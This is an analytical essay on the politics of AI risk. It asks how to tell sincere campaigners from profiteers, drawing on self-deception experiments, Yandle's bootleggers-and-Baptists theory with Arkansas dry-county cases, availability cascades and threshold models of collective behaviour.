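# Sincere concern and cynical exploitation in the politics of AI risk

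## What separates a sincere campaigner from an exploiter?

AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes a catastrophe, up to human extinction. People who take it seriously mostly worry about two routes. Developers might build systems more capable than humans, fail to give them the intended goals, and lose control of them. Or people might deliberately use AI to do enormous harm, for instance by designing a biological weapon. Some writers add a slower route, "gradual disempowerment", in which humans hand over more and more decisions to machines until humans no longer control their own institutions. Nearer harms, unrelated to extinction, include job loss, surveillance, cyberattacks, sexual deepfakes, and chatbots that harm children.

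The public worries more about AI's nearer harms than about existential risk. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* (April 2026) cites a Seismic poll in which existential risk ranked last among people's concerns about AI in every demographic group. People are still uneasy about AI in general. The article also cites an NBC News poll in which American voters gave AI a worse net rating than ICE, the immigration enforcement agency.

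Several groups voice these fears, and they don't all fear the same thing:

- Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend. Two of the most pessimistic, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, long treated mass persuasion as a distraction and have recently turned to it.
- Pause campaigners, such as PauseAI and Stop the AI Race, who want developers to halt. Their crowds are small. A march on the San Francisco office of Anthropic, the company behind the AI model Claude, drew a couple of hundred people at most in March 2026.
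- Child-safety groups and trade unions, who campaign mainly about nearer harms.
- Leaders of AI companies, who warn about a technology they are also selling.
- Politicians. Senator Bernie Sanders, who has spent his career attacking the power of billionaires, sat down with Yudkowsky and Soares in February 2026.

Almost everyone on this list gains donations, votes, members or customers from the worry, and critics have accused Anthropic in particular of talking up danger for commercial advantage. Outsiders have little evidence for judging such charges. Richard Ngo, a researcher who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, said in a survey quoted by Transformer that it is "difficult to know how much to trust stated motivations" when they lead to the same outcomes as a deliberate pursuit of power.

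### Belief, motive, gain and conduct

Arguments about sincerity often conflate what a person believes, why they speak, what they stand to gain, and what they do. For example, a cybersecurity firm might pay a lobbyist to tell legislators that AI will soon be able to empty bank accounts. Her disclosure forms would prove that she gains from the claim, but not that she disbelieves it, since she may have taken the job because the danger worried her. Yet even a sincere belief may have nothing to do with why she speaks, if she would testify just as warmly for any client who paid.

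A sincere campaigner promotes a concern because she thinks it is true and important. An exploiter promotes it for money, votes or advantage, and would do so whether or not it were true. She needn't think the claim is false, only not care whether it is true. We could tell the two apart if we could find out whether a campaigner would keep warning legislators if the money stopped, and whether she would stop if she became convinced that the warning was false.

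Outsiders cannot observe belief or motive directly, so they infer them from conduct. The most useful evidence is a costly signal, an act that demands more sacrifice than a person who did not hold the belief would accept. It can be hard to tell how much someone sacrificed. When Jacob Coxon resigned from a well-paid job at Anthropic in September 2026 to warn the public about AI, the resignation looked like a costly signal. Karpf (2026), in *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, predicted that Coxon would have another well-paid job in AI safety within a week. If that prediction was right, Coxon gave up much less than it seemed.

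The grid below crosses belief with gain. All the people in it are invented.

| | Gains if the fear spreads | Gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| **Believes AI is dangerous** | An engineer quits her job because AI frightens her, and founds a company that sells safety tests to AI developers. | A retired teacher prints leaflets at his own expense and hands them out at the railway station. |
| **Does not believe it** | A consultant who thinks the whole subject is science fiction sells the same safety tests. | A student signs a petition because his flatmate asked him to, and forgets about it. |

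The engineer is a mixed actor, who sincerely holds the concern and also profits from it, while the consultant is an exploiter. They could have the same slides, prices and customers, and an accountant with full access to both companies' books could not tell which was which. The consultant's gain looks damning only because the table also includes what he thinks.

People seem to infer motives from self-interest too readily. Lyu, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Self-interest Is Overestimated*, repeated a well-known 1998 study with 800 Americans and 799 Britons. Participants overestimated how much a payment would affect other people's willingness to give blood, and how much being a smoker would affect other people's views on smoking policy. The errors were sizeable, at roughly 0.6 and 0.8 of a standard deviation. A company with billions at stake, however, may follow its interest much more closely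 than a smoker does. The finding is a reason to be wary of assuming that self-interest explains a company's position, but it does not show that any particular company is sincere.

*Tainted altruism*, a replication with 501 people, confirmed that observers judge a choice less ethical when it has both altruistic and commercial motives than when it is purely selfish. This suggests that an engineer who is frightened of AI but also has a commercial motive would get harsher press than a rival who claimed to care only about revenue.

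The grid sorts people by their relation to one claim, so the same person can fall into different cells for different claims. John Sherman, who runs an advocacy group called the AI Risk Network, told Transformer that extinction is his primary concern, but that the movement should take "side roads" through people's worries about their children and about data centres. Sherman may well share those worries. A campaigner who didn't, and who raised them only to draw crowds, would be sincere about extinction but an exploiter about data centres.

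### Mixed actors and self-deception

Belief and gain probably aren't independent, though the grid has so far treated them as if they were. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers argued from the 1970s onwards that people deceive themselves because it makes them better at deceiving others. *The evolution and psychology of self-deception* (von Hippel and Trivers, 2011) gives the fullest statement of the theory. A conscious liar gives off cues that may reveal the lie, must work to keep the truth and the story apart, and faces retaliation if found out. Someone who has come to believe the story avoids the cues and the extra work, and can expect milder treatment when the truth emerges. They also sound more confident than the facts warrant, which helps in most social settings. If the theory is right, someone who starts as an exploiter may become a mixed actor without noticing.

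*Deception and Self-Deception* (Schwardmann and van der Weele, 2019) provides the cleanest test of whether expecting to persuade others makes people more confident themselves. The researchers gave 288 people an intelligence test, then told half of them that they could earn €15 by convincing strangers, face to face, that they had done well. Before the persuasion began, everyone privately estimated their chance of having scored in the top two of a group of four, under a payment scheme that made honesty the best strategy. Those who expected to persuade others put their chances at 62.0% on average, and the rest at 57.8%. This gap was barely statistically significant, and was no longer significant when the researchers excluded one unusually pessimistic participant. A second experiment with 400 people found a larger gap, 60.8% against 54.4%.

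The other half of Trivers's idea is that believing a claim helps a person persuade others of it. To test this, the researchers gave the would-be persuaders feedback that was sometimes wrong, which shifted their confidence at random. Each extra percentage point of private confidence raised the listeners' estimates by about a third of a point. The researchers expected a bigger advantage with listeners who had taken a short lesson in spotting lies, but found no advantage at all with them.

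Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2022), in *Self-Persuasion*, found a similar effect outside the laboratory, at international debating competitions where the organisers randomly assign each debater a side. Debaters' factual beliefs and their confidence in the position shifted towards their assigned side. The shift was smaller than in laboratory studies, but it persisted after an hour of argument with the other side and when the reward for accuracy was ten times larger. Interviewed by Kish (2022) for *Polarized Speech*, Schwardmann thought the result offered some insight into how politicians' beliefs evolve.

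Other results fit the theory less well. Wright, Berry and colleagues (2015), in *Good Liars Are Neither 'Dark' Nor Self-Deceptive*, had 75 people take turns lying and telling the truth about their opinions. Those who scored high on a questionnaire measure of self-deception were less credible overall and felt less confident when they lied. Listeners could tell lies from truth only 51.5% of the time, barely better than chance. This is a problem for Trivers, because liars have little need to deceive themselves if others are so bad at detecting lies. Critics cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) add that a speaker who simply didn't care about the truth, like the exploiter, would deceive just as well and would keep an accurate picture of the world.

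The benefits may not last either. Lamba and Nityananda (2014), in *Self-Deceived Individuals Are Better at Deceiving Others*, found that classmates also overrated students who overrated themselves, but less so as they got to know them. Moldoveanu and Visu-Petra (2025), in *Self-deception Beyond Speculation*, reviewed the field and found only a few direct tests of Trivers's idea, with some initial support and mixed results. They suggest that the results conflict partly because studies measured self-deception differently, since Wright and colleagues treated it as a personality trait and Schwardmann and van der Weele as a response to a situation.

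Advocates may also come to believe their own case because preparing an argument means spending hours with the evidence for one side. Zhang and Rand (2024), in *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People*, designed an experiment to separate this explanation from self-deception. They compared people paid to persuade others with people paid only to summarise one side's arguments. The published paper's title states the conclusion, *Self-persuasion does not imply self-deception* (2025). One-sided reading is a good explanation for the debaters but a weaker one for the people in the intelligence-test experiment, who had no brief to study.

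Whatever the mechanism, it is fairly clear that people who will profit from persuading others tend to move towards the view they are paid to argue. The shift is modest, at four to six percentage points. That doesn't show that a salary can turn a sceptic into a believer, although ten years inside a company might have more effect than an hour in a laboratory. The experiments do undermine the idea that a sincere speaker must be unbiased.

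According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Alfred Mele holds that self-deception requires a false belief and that the person's own evidence must point the other way. A critic who says that AI company founders have deceived themselves about extinction is therefore assuming that the danger isn't real. Without an independent argument for that assumption, the critic can say only that the founders' belief is convenient.

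### The same tests for opponents of regulation

The grid also applies to people who oppose AI regulation, who claim roughly that the danger is small or that rules would do more harm than good. An oncologist with no shares in any AI company is a sincere optimist if she thinks that AI will find new cancer drugs and that every year of delay means more deaths. A venture capitalist who agrees with her, and whose fund would lose money under strict rules, is a mixed actor. His lobbyist may have no opinion about AI, which would make the lobbyist an exploiter.

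The groups on this side include Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which are US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate with candidates. Venture capitalists and AI executives back it, and according to Transformer it has reported raising more than $75 million and claims to have raised $140 million. People invest in AI partly because they are optimistic about it, so the backers' belief may well have come before their financial stake, and the stake doesn't show that they are insincere about regulation. The invented engineer with her testing company is the same case on the other side. Belief and gain can be linked because money distorts belief, as Trivers would expect, or because belief decides where people put their money and careers, and a list of donors isn't enough to tell which.

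Opponents of regulation also use the argument from gain. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has dismissed efforts to publicise AI risk as "propaganda" funded by "unaccountable dark money". Anyone who thinks such funding discredits a message should at least ask who funds the opposition to it.

Groups can drift as well as individuals, on both sides. Trivers's example was NASA before the Challenger disaster of 1986. The agency had strong incentives to believe the shuttle's O-ring seals were safe, and its decision-makers sidelined the staff who knew better. An AI company or an investment fund that needs its product to be harmless is in a similar position. Karpf makes a similar accusation against AI safety researchers, most of whom he places in the Rationalist community, an online movement devoted to clear thinking. In his view, its members have talked each other into extreme conclusions,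 and their jobs, fortunes and love lives depend on the same circle of people.

### Fact, truth and legitimacy

Three questions remain, and each needs its own evidence. The first is who believes what, who gains, and who has acted against their own interests, which donation records, internal emails and resignations can help to settle. The second is whether AI is in fact dangerous, and the evidence for that comes from tests of AI systems and from arguments about what future systems will do. The third is legitimacy, meaning whether a movement, or a law it wins, deserves public acceptance given how it came about. The relevant facts include who paid, whether they said so, and whether other people had a fair chance to object. Bruce Yandle's theory of bootleggers and Baptists, in which moral campaigners and profiteers back the same law, explains how such laws pass but not whether they are good.

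In one essay, Karpf accepts that the insiders who warn of extinction mean what they say, but he thinks they are wrong about superintelligence. He expects the real damage to come from companies making everything worse in a rush towards an imaginary future. He also opposes letting the industry design its own restraints, and wants to slow it down through local fights over data centres. If every one of those insiders were proved to have been lying, he would be wrong about their sincerity, but the rest of his argument would be unaffected.

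## How can believers and profit-seekers win the same law?

In 1976 the economist Bruce Yandle joined the Council on Wage and Price Stability, a federal body that reviewed other agencies' proposed regulations. He had seen many rules that cost a great deal and achieved little, and he expected to teach regulators basic economics. Many of them already knew it. More surprisingly, the companies that had to obey the expensive rules didn't always oppose them, and some were afraid he would get rid of them.

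Yandle based his explanation in *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) on the laws that once closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked them because the laws removed their legal competition for one day a week.

A politician who handed the bootleggers a monopoly on Sunday trade would have trouble explaining it to voters. The Baptists give him a reason he can state in public, and the bootleggers give him money out of the profits they expect from the law. The two groups don't need to meet or approve of each other. Once the law passes, the Baptists watch for bars that open anyway, so the bootleggers get their competitors policed for free. Officials are content too, because a rule that closes every bar is easy to administer.

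By 1999, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle had turned this story into a general claim about social regulation, which covers areas such as health, safety and the environment. He argued that such regulation lasts when both kinds of group demand it, and that neither moral argument nor campaign money is enough alone. Economists already had theories in which industries capture their regulators or outbid each other for political favours. Yandle called his contribution a footnote to that work, explaining how public-interest arguments can end up serving private interests. Free-market think tanks took up the theory, and Marc Andreessen has since applied it to AI companies that ask for safety rules.

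A bootlegger isn't quite the same as an exploiter, because he may promote nothing himself and instead pay the politicians while the Baptists make the moral arguments. Many people are also part bootlegger and part Baptist. In a 2014 book on the theory, published by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Yandle and his grandson Adam Smith conclude that "we are all at least a little bit Bootlegger, a little bit Baptist".

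### The fine print

Baptists mostly care about a law's principle and bootleggers about its details. A Baptist might welcome a ban on drinking on Sundays. A bootlegger would oppose it, since he wants people to drink as much as ever and to buy their alcohol from him. He will support only a ban on Sunday sales at legal shops.

Yandle therefore looked for signs of bootleggers in the small print of regulations. His clues include:

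- rules that require a particular technology, which suit a company that already uses it or, better still, owns the patent
- stricter standards for new factories than for old ones, which make it expensive for a newcomer to compete
- grandfather clauses, which exempt those already in business
- special reviews that only new plants have to pass.

His main example was a 1977 rule that required every new coal-fired power station in the US to install scrubbers, even if it burned clean coal. A performance standard instead sets a limit and lets each firm find the cheapest way to meet it. A company protecting its market position has less use for that kind of rule, because a rival may find a cheaper way to comply.

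Sometimes both groups can benefit from a simple limit on output. In the early 1990s, court decisions and regulations protecting the northern spotted owl restricted logging on 320,000 acres belonging to the timber company Weyerhaeuser. They also closed more than five million acres of federal forest to logging, and the price of lumber rose sharply. Weyerhaeuser's earnings for the first quarter of 1992 were 81% higher than a year earlier. Yandle adds that the company employed biologists to look for owl habitat on land it didn't own.

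These clues are weaker than they look, because officials might write both provisions without any help from a company that stood to profit. Yandle himself noted in 1983 that regulators want to avoid mistakes, keep enforcement cheap and stay out of trouble with legislators. A rule that names a machine is easy to check, because an inspector only has to see whether the machine is there. An exemption for existing factories avoids a fight with the people who work in them.

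Bootleggers may matter more for keeping a rule than for getting it passed. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), a working paper by an economist with long experience in government, finds that companies generally say they want less regulation but often join coalitions to oppose particular repeals. A firm that has already paid to comply has a reason to oppose a repeal that would spare its competitors the expense.

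### Who pays whom?

The two groups can be more or less closely connected. According to the John Locke Foundation (2015), Smith and Yandle describe four arrangements:

- Covert: the bootleggers adopt the Baptists' language themselves. In 1998, for example, corn growers whose ethanol subsidy was under attack in Congress marked Earth Day by praising what ethanol did for the climate.
- Non-cooperative: the two groups pursue the same goal separately.
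- Cooperative: the bootleggers support the Baptists' organisations.
- Coordinated: the government brings them together. Smith and Yandle's example is President Clinton, who united the housing industry with campaigners for home ownership to change lending standards.

A company has to make the moral argument itself only in the covert arrangement, and even then it might believe what it says. The corn growers probably found it easy to believe that ethanol was good for the planet.

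When bootleggers and Baptists cooperate, the bootleggers must decide how much to pay the Baptists. Shogren (1990), in *The optimal subsidization of Baptists by bootleggers*, modelled this decision mathematically and found that the best amount is more than zero unless a particular set of conditions holds. The subsidy makes the law politically easier to support, because the public sees a moral campaign instead of an industry asking for a favour.

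Suppose a liquor-store owner will lose $500,000 if the next county legalises alcohol sales. Giving $10,000 to a lobbyist would cut the risk by one percentage point, which is worth only $5,000 to him. Giving it to a church campaign would cut the risk by four points, which is worth $20,000. He should keep giving to the church until another $10,000 buys less than a two-point reduction. If the church would have campaigned just as hard without his money, or if news of the gift would wreck its campaign, he should give nothing.

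Economists use the term "rent-seeking" for spending that aims to extract profits through politics. If bootleggers spend through Baptists, their rent-seeking looks like public-spirited campaigning, and estimates of it will be too low. *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the risks of rent seeking* (McLaughlin, Smith and Sobel, 2019) quotes Shogren's conclusion that measuring rent-seeking "may be impossible". He may well be right, but his conclusion also gives anyone who finds no evidence of a subsidy an excuse to believe in one anyway.

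### Dry counties in Arkansas

Arkansas has an almost literal version of Yandle's story, with licensed liquor shops in place of the bootleggers. Its counties can vote to ban the sale of alcohol. People in a "dry" county who want whiskey often drive to a shop just over the county line, so the shop's owner has a financial reason to want the county to stay dry. The Los Angeles Times' *A spirited fight breaks out over local alcohol bans in Arkansas* (2014) describes one such owner, Mary Jackson of 67 Liquor in Possum Grape, who feared new competition if the bans ended.

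Horpedahl (2020), in *Arkansas' Alcohol Fight*, studied attempts to legalise alcohol sales in dry counties. Committees campaigning on these questions must disclose their funders to the state, so he could see which side the liquor stores paid and how much. He used newspapers and church newsletters to find out what religious groups did that didn't involve spending money.

The fight is mainly about signatures. Since 1993, campaigners have needed 38% of a county's registered voters to sign a petition before the question can go on the ballot. Turnout is rarely above 50%, so a petition that qualifies already has enough supporters to win. Horpedahl counted at least 21 attempts to legalise sales. Ten reached the ballot, and all ten passed. Opponents therefore waste their money when they try to persuade voters, and should instead pay lawyers to challenge the signatures.

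Church groups didn't see this at first. In an article for the Cato Institute, Horpedahl describes how, in 2006, a Marion County committee raised less than $2,000, spent most of it on signs and newspaper ads, and lost.

Two years later, opponents in Sharp County did much better. One committee raised about $18,000, roughly $17,000 of it from churches. Another raised just over $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors across the state line in Missouri. The two committees together spent 94.5% of their budgets on legal fees, and the question never reached the voters.

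The Arkansas Supreme Court's *Save Energy Reap Taxes v. Shaw* (2008) gives the details. The county clerk had accepted 4,620 signatures, 251 more than the petitioners needed. A judge then struck out 461. He rejected all 238 signatures on 23 pages where he concluded that some people had signed for others. He rejected another 222 because the canvasser had signed her sworn statements before taking them to the notary, who was supposed to watch her sign. He rejected the last one because a husband had signed for his wife.

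Neither main defect alone would have defeated the petition, since each invalidated fewer than 251 signatures. Finding both took lawyers, and the judge also relied on a forensic document examiner. So the money plausibly made the difference, but only because the petition was defective.

In 2012 the petitioners tried again and won. This time no liquor-store committee opposed them. A church-funded group raised about $11,000, spent over three-quarters of it on advertising, and paid nothing for lawyers. Horpedahl takes this as evidence that the Baptists needed the bootleggers. But they may have needed better tactics just as much, since $11,000 would have bought at least some legal advice. The petitioners may also have been more careful the second time, having already lost once over paperwork. Something similar may have happened in Clark County, which went wet two years after the Arkansas Supreme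 Court threw out a petition that the local court had accepted (*Mays v. Cole*, 2008).

Horpedahl's figures for other counties follow the same pattern, with one exception.

| County and year | Liquor sellers' spending or fundraising against legalisation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Marion, 2006 | little or none | legalised |
| Sharp, 2008 | $56,000 | petition failed |
| Sharp, 2012 | none | legalised |
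| Craighead, 2014 | $119,900 | petition failed |
| Faulkner, 2014 | $280,000 | petition failed |
| Saline, 2014 | $157,500 | legalised |
| Johnson, 2016 | over $300,000 | petition failed |

Eleven counties legalised alcohol sales between 2006 and 2020, and Saline was the only one where liquor sellers had spent heavily to oppose it. They faced a campaign with more than $700,000, most of it from Walmart, which wanted to sell alcohol there. A county judge ruled that the petition had too few signatures, but the state's supreme court reversed that ruling four days before the election in *Our Community, Our Dollars v. Bullock* (Goodson, 2014). So both sides included profit-seekers, and the side that wanted fewer restrictions also used public-spirited language, as the name "Our Community, Our Dollars" suggests.

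### Did the money decide it?

Liquor stores choose which petitions to fight. An owner who hears that the petitioners have thousands of signatures to spare would be foolish to hire a lawyer. If the stores spent money only where they expected to win, their spending would be correlated with victory even if it had no effect. That could explain why they stayed out of Sharp County in 2012. Horpedahl doesn't know their reason, and says only that they must have decided it was no longer in their interest to fight.

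Geography could provide a better test. Some dry counties border only other dry counties, so no liquor store is close enough to have a stake in whether they legalise sales. If those counties legalised more often than similar ones with a wet neighbour, the stores' expectations couldn't explain the difference, but their money probably would.

The stores spent heavily in Saline and lost, which is some evidence that they didn't only back winners. Other cases suggest that petitions can fail even when liquor money plays little part. In Independence County in 2016, according to Justia's *Keep Our Dollars in Independence County v. Mitchell* (2017), the county clerk refused to count 424 otherwise valid signatures because someone from outside the county had signed the same pages. In Newton County in 2014, neither side registered a committee. A pastor announced that his church would display the names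 of everyone who signed, supposedly so that people could check for forgeries, and the petition failed. But he had done the same in Boone County in 2010, and that petition succeeded.

*Bootleggers, Baptists and ballots* concludes that its results confirm Yandle's theory of tacit coalitions. The results show that such coalitions exist and that churches without liquor money usually lose. They are much weaker evidence on whether liquor stores need churches, because Horpedahl usually found religious opposition wherever he found liquor money, leaving hardly any cases of stores acting alone. A judge who is counting signatures also doesn't need a moral reason to reject them, so the stores' lawyers might have won in Sharp County even if every church had stayed silent. Another article from the Cato Institute suggests that if one group must act alone, the bootleggers will probably do better.

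The 38% rule might be the kind of fine print that Yandle had in mind. Harper (2016), in *A Spirited Revolution*, reports that Michael Langley, a former head of the state's alcohol regulator, thought legislators had set the bar so high partly to protect county-line liquor stores. The law's sponsor said that frequent elections were dividing communities. Harper also traces the rule to a 1986 vote in which Conway County came within 33 votes of going dry. A high bar protects existing stores by making it hard for their own county to ban them and for the county next door to license competitors.

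Restaurants in dry counties can still serve alcohol if they register as private clubs, and by 2013 the state had issued about 260 permits for these clubs. This is roughly what Yandle would expect, because the remaining restrictions limit where people can buy a bottle more than whether they can drink. However, legislators justified the clubs as a way to attract tourists, and there is no sign that liquor stores asked for them.

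### Why not just set up a front group?

Bootleggers who need a moral voice may find it simpler to invent one than to rely on a congregation. Campaigners call this astroturfing, which means presenting a campaign as independent and popular while hiding the interest that pays for it. The Arkansas liquor stores came close in Craighead County, where stores in two neighbouring counties provided all the money for committees called "Local Citizens for Safety and Prosperity" and "Craighead Pride". The names didn't show who was paying, but anyone could find out from the committees' disclosure reports.

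The stores still benefited from real Baptists. When a local television station interviewed an opponent of legalisation, it chose Bobby Hester of the Arkansas Family Coalition, a religious group, who called the people gathering signatures "a bunch of greedy carpet baggers". The station's coverage didn't mention the liquor stores' donations. Hester's group could also reach whole congregations through their ministers, which a committee with only money and a reassuring name can't do. Its newsletter asked readers to give its statistics to their ministers, who could pass them on.

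Real believers are also safer for companies to stand behind than a paid front group. McLaughlin and colleagues argue that companies which openly use politics for profit risk a public backlash, and that money alone can't remove this risk. A front group stops being useful once a reporter finds out who pays for it. A church found to be on the same side as a liquor store may be embarrassed, but its members still believe what they did before. They will probably also keep watching for illegal sales long after a paid campaigner has moved on to another client.

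The drawback of working with churches is that bootleggers can't control them. In Sharp County the liquor and church committees sued separately, and the church group was unhappy when the court joined the cases. One of its members told a newspaper that taking alcohol money was "always out of the question". The Baptists there would have refused Shogren's subsidy. But in the city of Jacksonville, a pastor who couldn't raise enough from local churches turned to nearby liquor stores, and explained that "they were honest with me, and I was honest with them". Horpedahl found few open alliances like this one. Churches that want one county dry may also want the next one dry, which would put their allies out of business. A bootlegger might therefore prefer a front group if he cares about the exact wording of a law, and a church if he mainly needs credibility.

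### What would count against the theory?

Yandle wrote in 1999 that once people understand the theory, bootleggers and Baptists seem to be everywhere. That is a problem for anyone who wants to test the theory, because it's hard to imagine a law that wouldn't fit. Almost every law makes somebody richer, and almost every industry can find somebody with a moral argument. Yandle applied the roles even to governments and cabinet ministers. He cast the European Union as a bootlegger because it wanted the United States to bear more of the cost of cutting carbon emissions, and he had the US agriculture secretary putting on "Baptist clothing" to defend ethanol.

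A testable version of the theory would have to claim more than that somebody profits. For example, it could predict that moral campaigns with a paying beneficiary succeed more often than similar campaigns without one. To check this, a researcher has to count failures as well as successes, as Horpedahl did; a collection of striking stories isn't enough. The beneficiaries should also have lobbied for the helpful details before anyone wrote them into the law. And if the profits disappear, the law should weaken even if the moral campaigners haven't changed their minds. The original coalition doesn't have a great record on durability. Yandle admitted in 1983 that although bootleggers and Baptists may have agitated for a century, the saloon was still there, usually even on Sundays.

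McLaughlin and colleagues, one of whom is Yandle's co-author, attempted a statistical test. They reasoned that companies can find moral cover more easily for social regulation than for economic regulation, such as price controls, so lobbying should have more effect on social regulation. They compared lobbying and campaign donations with the volume of federal rules affecting 29 industries between 1998 and 2012. A 10% increase in lobbying went with roughly two percentage points more social regulation, relative to economic regulation. The difference was about half a percentage point for campaign donations.

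McLaughlin and colleagues acknowledge that causation could run the other way, with new environmental rules prompting companies to lobby against them. They say their argument would still partly hold, because companies would be responding to the risk of a backlash. But a chemical company that hires lobbyists to stop a rule isn't acting as a bootlegger, because bootleggers want the rule. The data also measure how many restrictions an industry faces but don't show which companies gain from them, and the theory depends on who gains.

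Case studies can do better if they follow the order of events. Adler, Meiners, Morriss and Yandle argued that public-health groups and cigarette companies had both pushed the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) towards strict rules on e-cigarettes. *E-Cigarette Regulation*, a reply in the Yale Journal on Regulation, objects that the theory went further than the facts supported. Congress had passed the most burdensome requirement, a review of new products before sale, in 2009, apparently without anyone thinking about e-cigarettes. The FDA was then trying to regulate them under a different law. A court later ruled that it had to use the tobacco law, so it could either impose the review or not regulate e-cigarettes at all. Apart from comments on child safety, the reply's writer knew of no tobacco company that had supported the FDA's plan.

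This is a good objection to the claim that cigarette companies caused the rule, but they could still have tried to shape or use it. The same reply reports that the parent company of R.J. Reynolds asked the FDA to ban refillable e-cigarettes when Reynolds made only non-refillable ones, which is the sort of detail a bootlegger would care about. The reply also accepts that Altria, the largest American cigarette company, had wanted the 2009 law to make it harder for new tobacco products to enter the market.

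Other laws seem to have no bootleggers. Smith and Yandle compared moral appeals without hidden financial beneficiaries to "a sailboat without a breeze". Lee, in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters*, replies with the example of laws against "price gouging", which stop shops from charging very high prices after a natural disaster. Local merchants might like a law that kept outside competitors away, but it would also hold down their own prices, so they would probably lose by it. There is no organised group of Baptists either. Lee thinks such laws pass because voters are angry. A single vote almost never decides an election, so voters can express anger in the polling booth without losing anything by it, and politicians know that voters will punish them if they seem to side with the gougers. If he is right, a law sometimes needs neither a financial backer nor a pressure group, as long as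 enough voters are already upset.

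## How does a fear spread when some who spread it do not believe it?

Lee's voters were already angry when politicians took notice of them. *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (Kuran and Sunstein, 1999) tries to explain how many people come to worry about the same thing at once. It starts from the availability heuristic, a mental shortcut in which people judge how likely something is by how easily they can think of an example. A passenger who has just read about a plane crash feels more nervous about flying, although flying is as safe as it was yesterday.

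An availability cascade can begin when people who use this shortcut listen to each other. The more often people hear a claim, the more plausible it seems, so more of them repeat it and more people hear it. Timur Kuran, an economist, and Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, think people join in partly because they learn from others and partly because they want to please them.

Kuran and Sunstein illustrate this learning with five people and a waste dump. Ames says the dump is dangerous. Barr has doubts, but drops them because Ames seems sure. Cotton would have dismissed the idea as silly if two people didn't already believe it. Douglas sees three worried people and joins them without further thought. Entin finds that all his friends agree and decides they can't all be wrong. Only Ames might know anything about the dump. Kuran and Sunstein don't consider the other four irrational, since few people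 have the time or training to study toxic waste for themselves.

People also join in to protect their reputations. An official who has seen reassuring data may endorse an alarming report anyway, because voters will punish anyone who looks weak on pollution. Someone who thinks the neighbours are overreacting may say nothing.

People who only pretend to share a fear can lead others to believe it. Kuran and Sunstein imagine a sceptical resident of Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, where a buried chemical dump caused a national scare in the late 1970s. At first she finds neighbours who share her doubts and newspaper editorials that express them. As the scare grows, other sceptics fall silent, and she begins to wonder whether she has missed something obvious. Eventually she joins in. Some of the people who convinced her may have privately shared her doubts.

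The process can also hide a danger. If people who warn about a real problem get a reputation as fanatics, those who privately agree with them will keep quiet, and everyone will underestimate how many people share the concern. Kuran and Sunstein think such neglect can cause many deaths.

Kuran and Sunstein use the term "availability entrepreneurs" for people who understand availability cascades and try to start or steer them. For example, companies that want limits on lawsuits publicise the most startling damages awards, and environmental groups publicise oil spills. Availability entrepreneurs may be exploiters or sincere believers. Kuran and Sunstein suspect that many, perhaps most, think the danger is more or less real, partly because everyone they know thinks so.

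Kuran and Sunstein's best example of mixed motives is the American news story that suicides rise around Christmas. In the figures they cite, the suicide rate over the holidays was normal or slightly low. Journalists got the story from suicide hotlines, which raise money most easily at the end of the tax year. Kuran and Sunstein decline to call this cynical, since the people who run the hotlines want to save lives, and the extra donations may save more people than the publicity harms.

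### One paid speaker or two?

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter gave a simple way to work out how far a cascade will go. He defined a person's threshold as the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. Someone with a threshold of zero will speak up alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have spoken.

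Suppose a town has 98 residents, each deciding whether to say publicly that AI is dangerous. One will speak once one other person has spoken, and another once two have. Nobody has a threshold of three. The other 96 have thresholds of 4, 5, 6 and so on up to 99. If nobody interferes, the town stays silent, because no resident will go first.

Now suppose a company that sells AI safety tests hires an outsider to speak. The resident with a threshold of one joins in, and then the resident with a threshold of two, which makes three speakers. The next resident has a threshold of four, so the process stops. A visiting journalist would conclude that hardly anyone in the town cares about AI.

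The company then hires a second outsider, who becomes the fourth person to speak. The resident with a threshold of four speaks next, then the one with a threshold of five, and so on through the whole town. The journalist now counts 100 worried people, 98 of them unpaid.

The residents' thresholds stayed the same, but the number of speakers was 0, 3 or 100 depending on two hired outsiders. So a handful of exploiters can decide whether a concern spreads, and the size of the outcry is a poor guide to what people privately believed beforehand. It is also an unreliable guide to what they believe afterwards, because neighbours may have persuaded some residents while others may only have wanted to fit in.

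The paid speakers mattered so much because the gap in the thresholds was only one person wide. If the other 96 residents had all been waiting for 40 people to speak, the company would have needed 38 paid speakers. And if two more people had lived in the town, one with a threshold of zero and one with a threshold of three, everyone would have spoken without payment. An investigator who later found the company's invoices might still blame it for the whole campaign, but evidence that someone paid for part of a campaign doesn't prove that the campaign needed the money.

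The example also assumes that the residents can't tell who is being paid. If they knew, they might ignore the hired speakers, and then nobody else would speak. Kuran and Sunstein similarly argue that at Love Canal, most listeners would have discounted reassuring data from a chemical manufacturers' association, and some would have suspected a cover-up.

Exploiters probably affect the outcome less in reality than they do in the example. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) revisited Granovetter's model and found that a little randomness in how individuals behave makes the outcome less sensitive to small changes in the group. In the town, a resident who spoke up on a whim could have been the fourth voice instead of an exploiter.

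Marc Andreessen, writing as pmarca in *Availability Cascades*, accepts that the size of a cascade does not show how important its topic is, and adds that many important topics never trigger one. By that reasoning, public alarm about AI is neither proof that AI is dangerous nor a sign that there is nothing to worry about.

### Who starts a panic?

Sociologists use "moral panic" for a burst of public alarm out of proportion to the threat. Erich Goode and Nachman Ben-Yehuda, in *Moral Panics* (1994), compare three accounts of where such panics come from:

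- The public: ordinary people are already anxious, and politicians and journalists give voice to a fear they didn't create.
- Elites: powerful people deliberately stir up a fear, usually to distract the public from problems whose solution would cost them something.
- Interest groups: professional bodies, police forces, campaigners and others in the middle of society promote a fear that concerns their own work. They may gain money or status from it, and may also believe every word.

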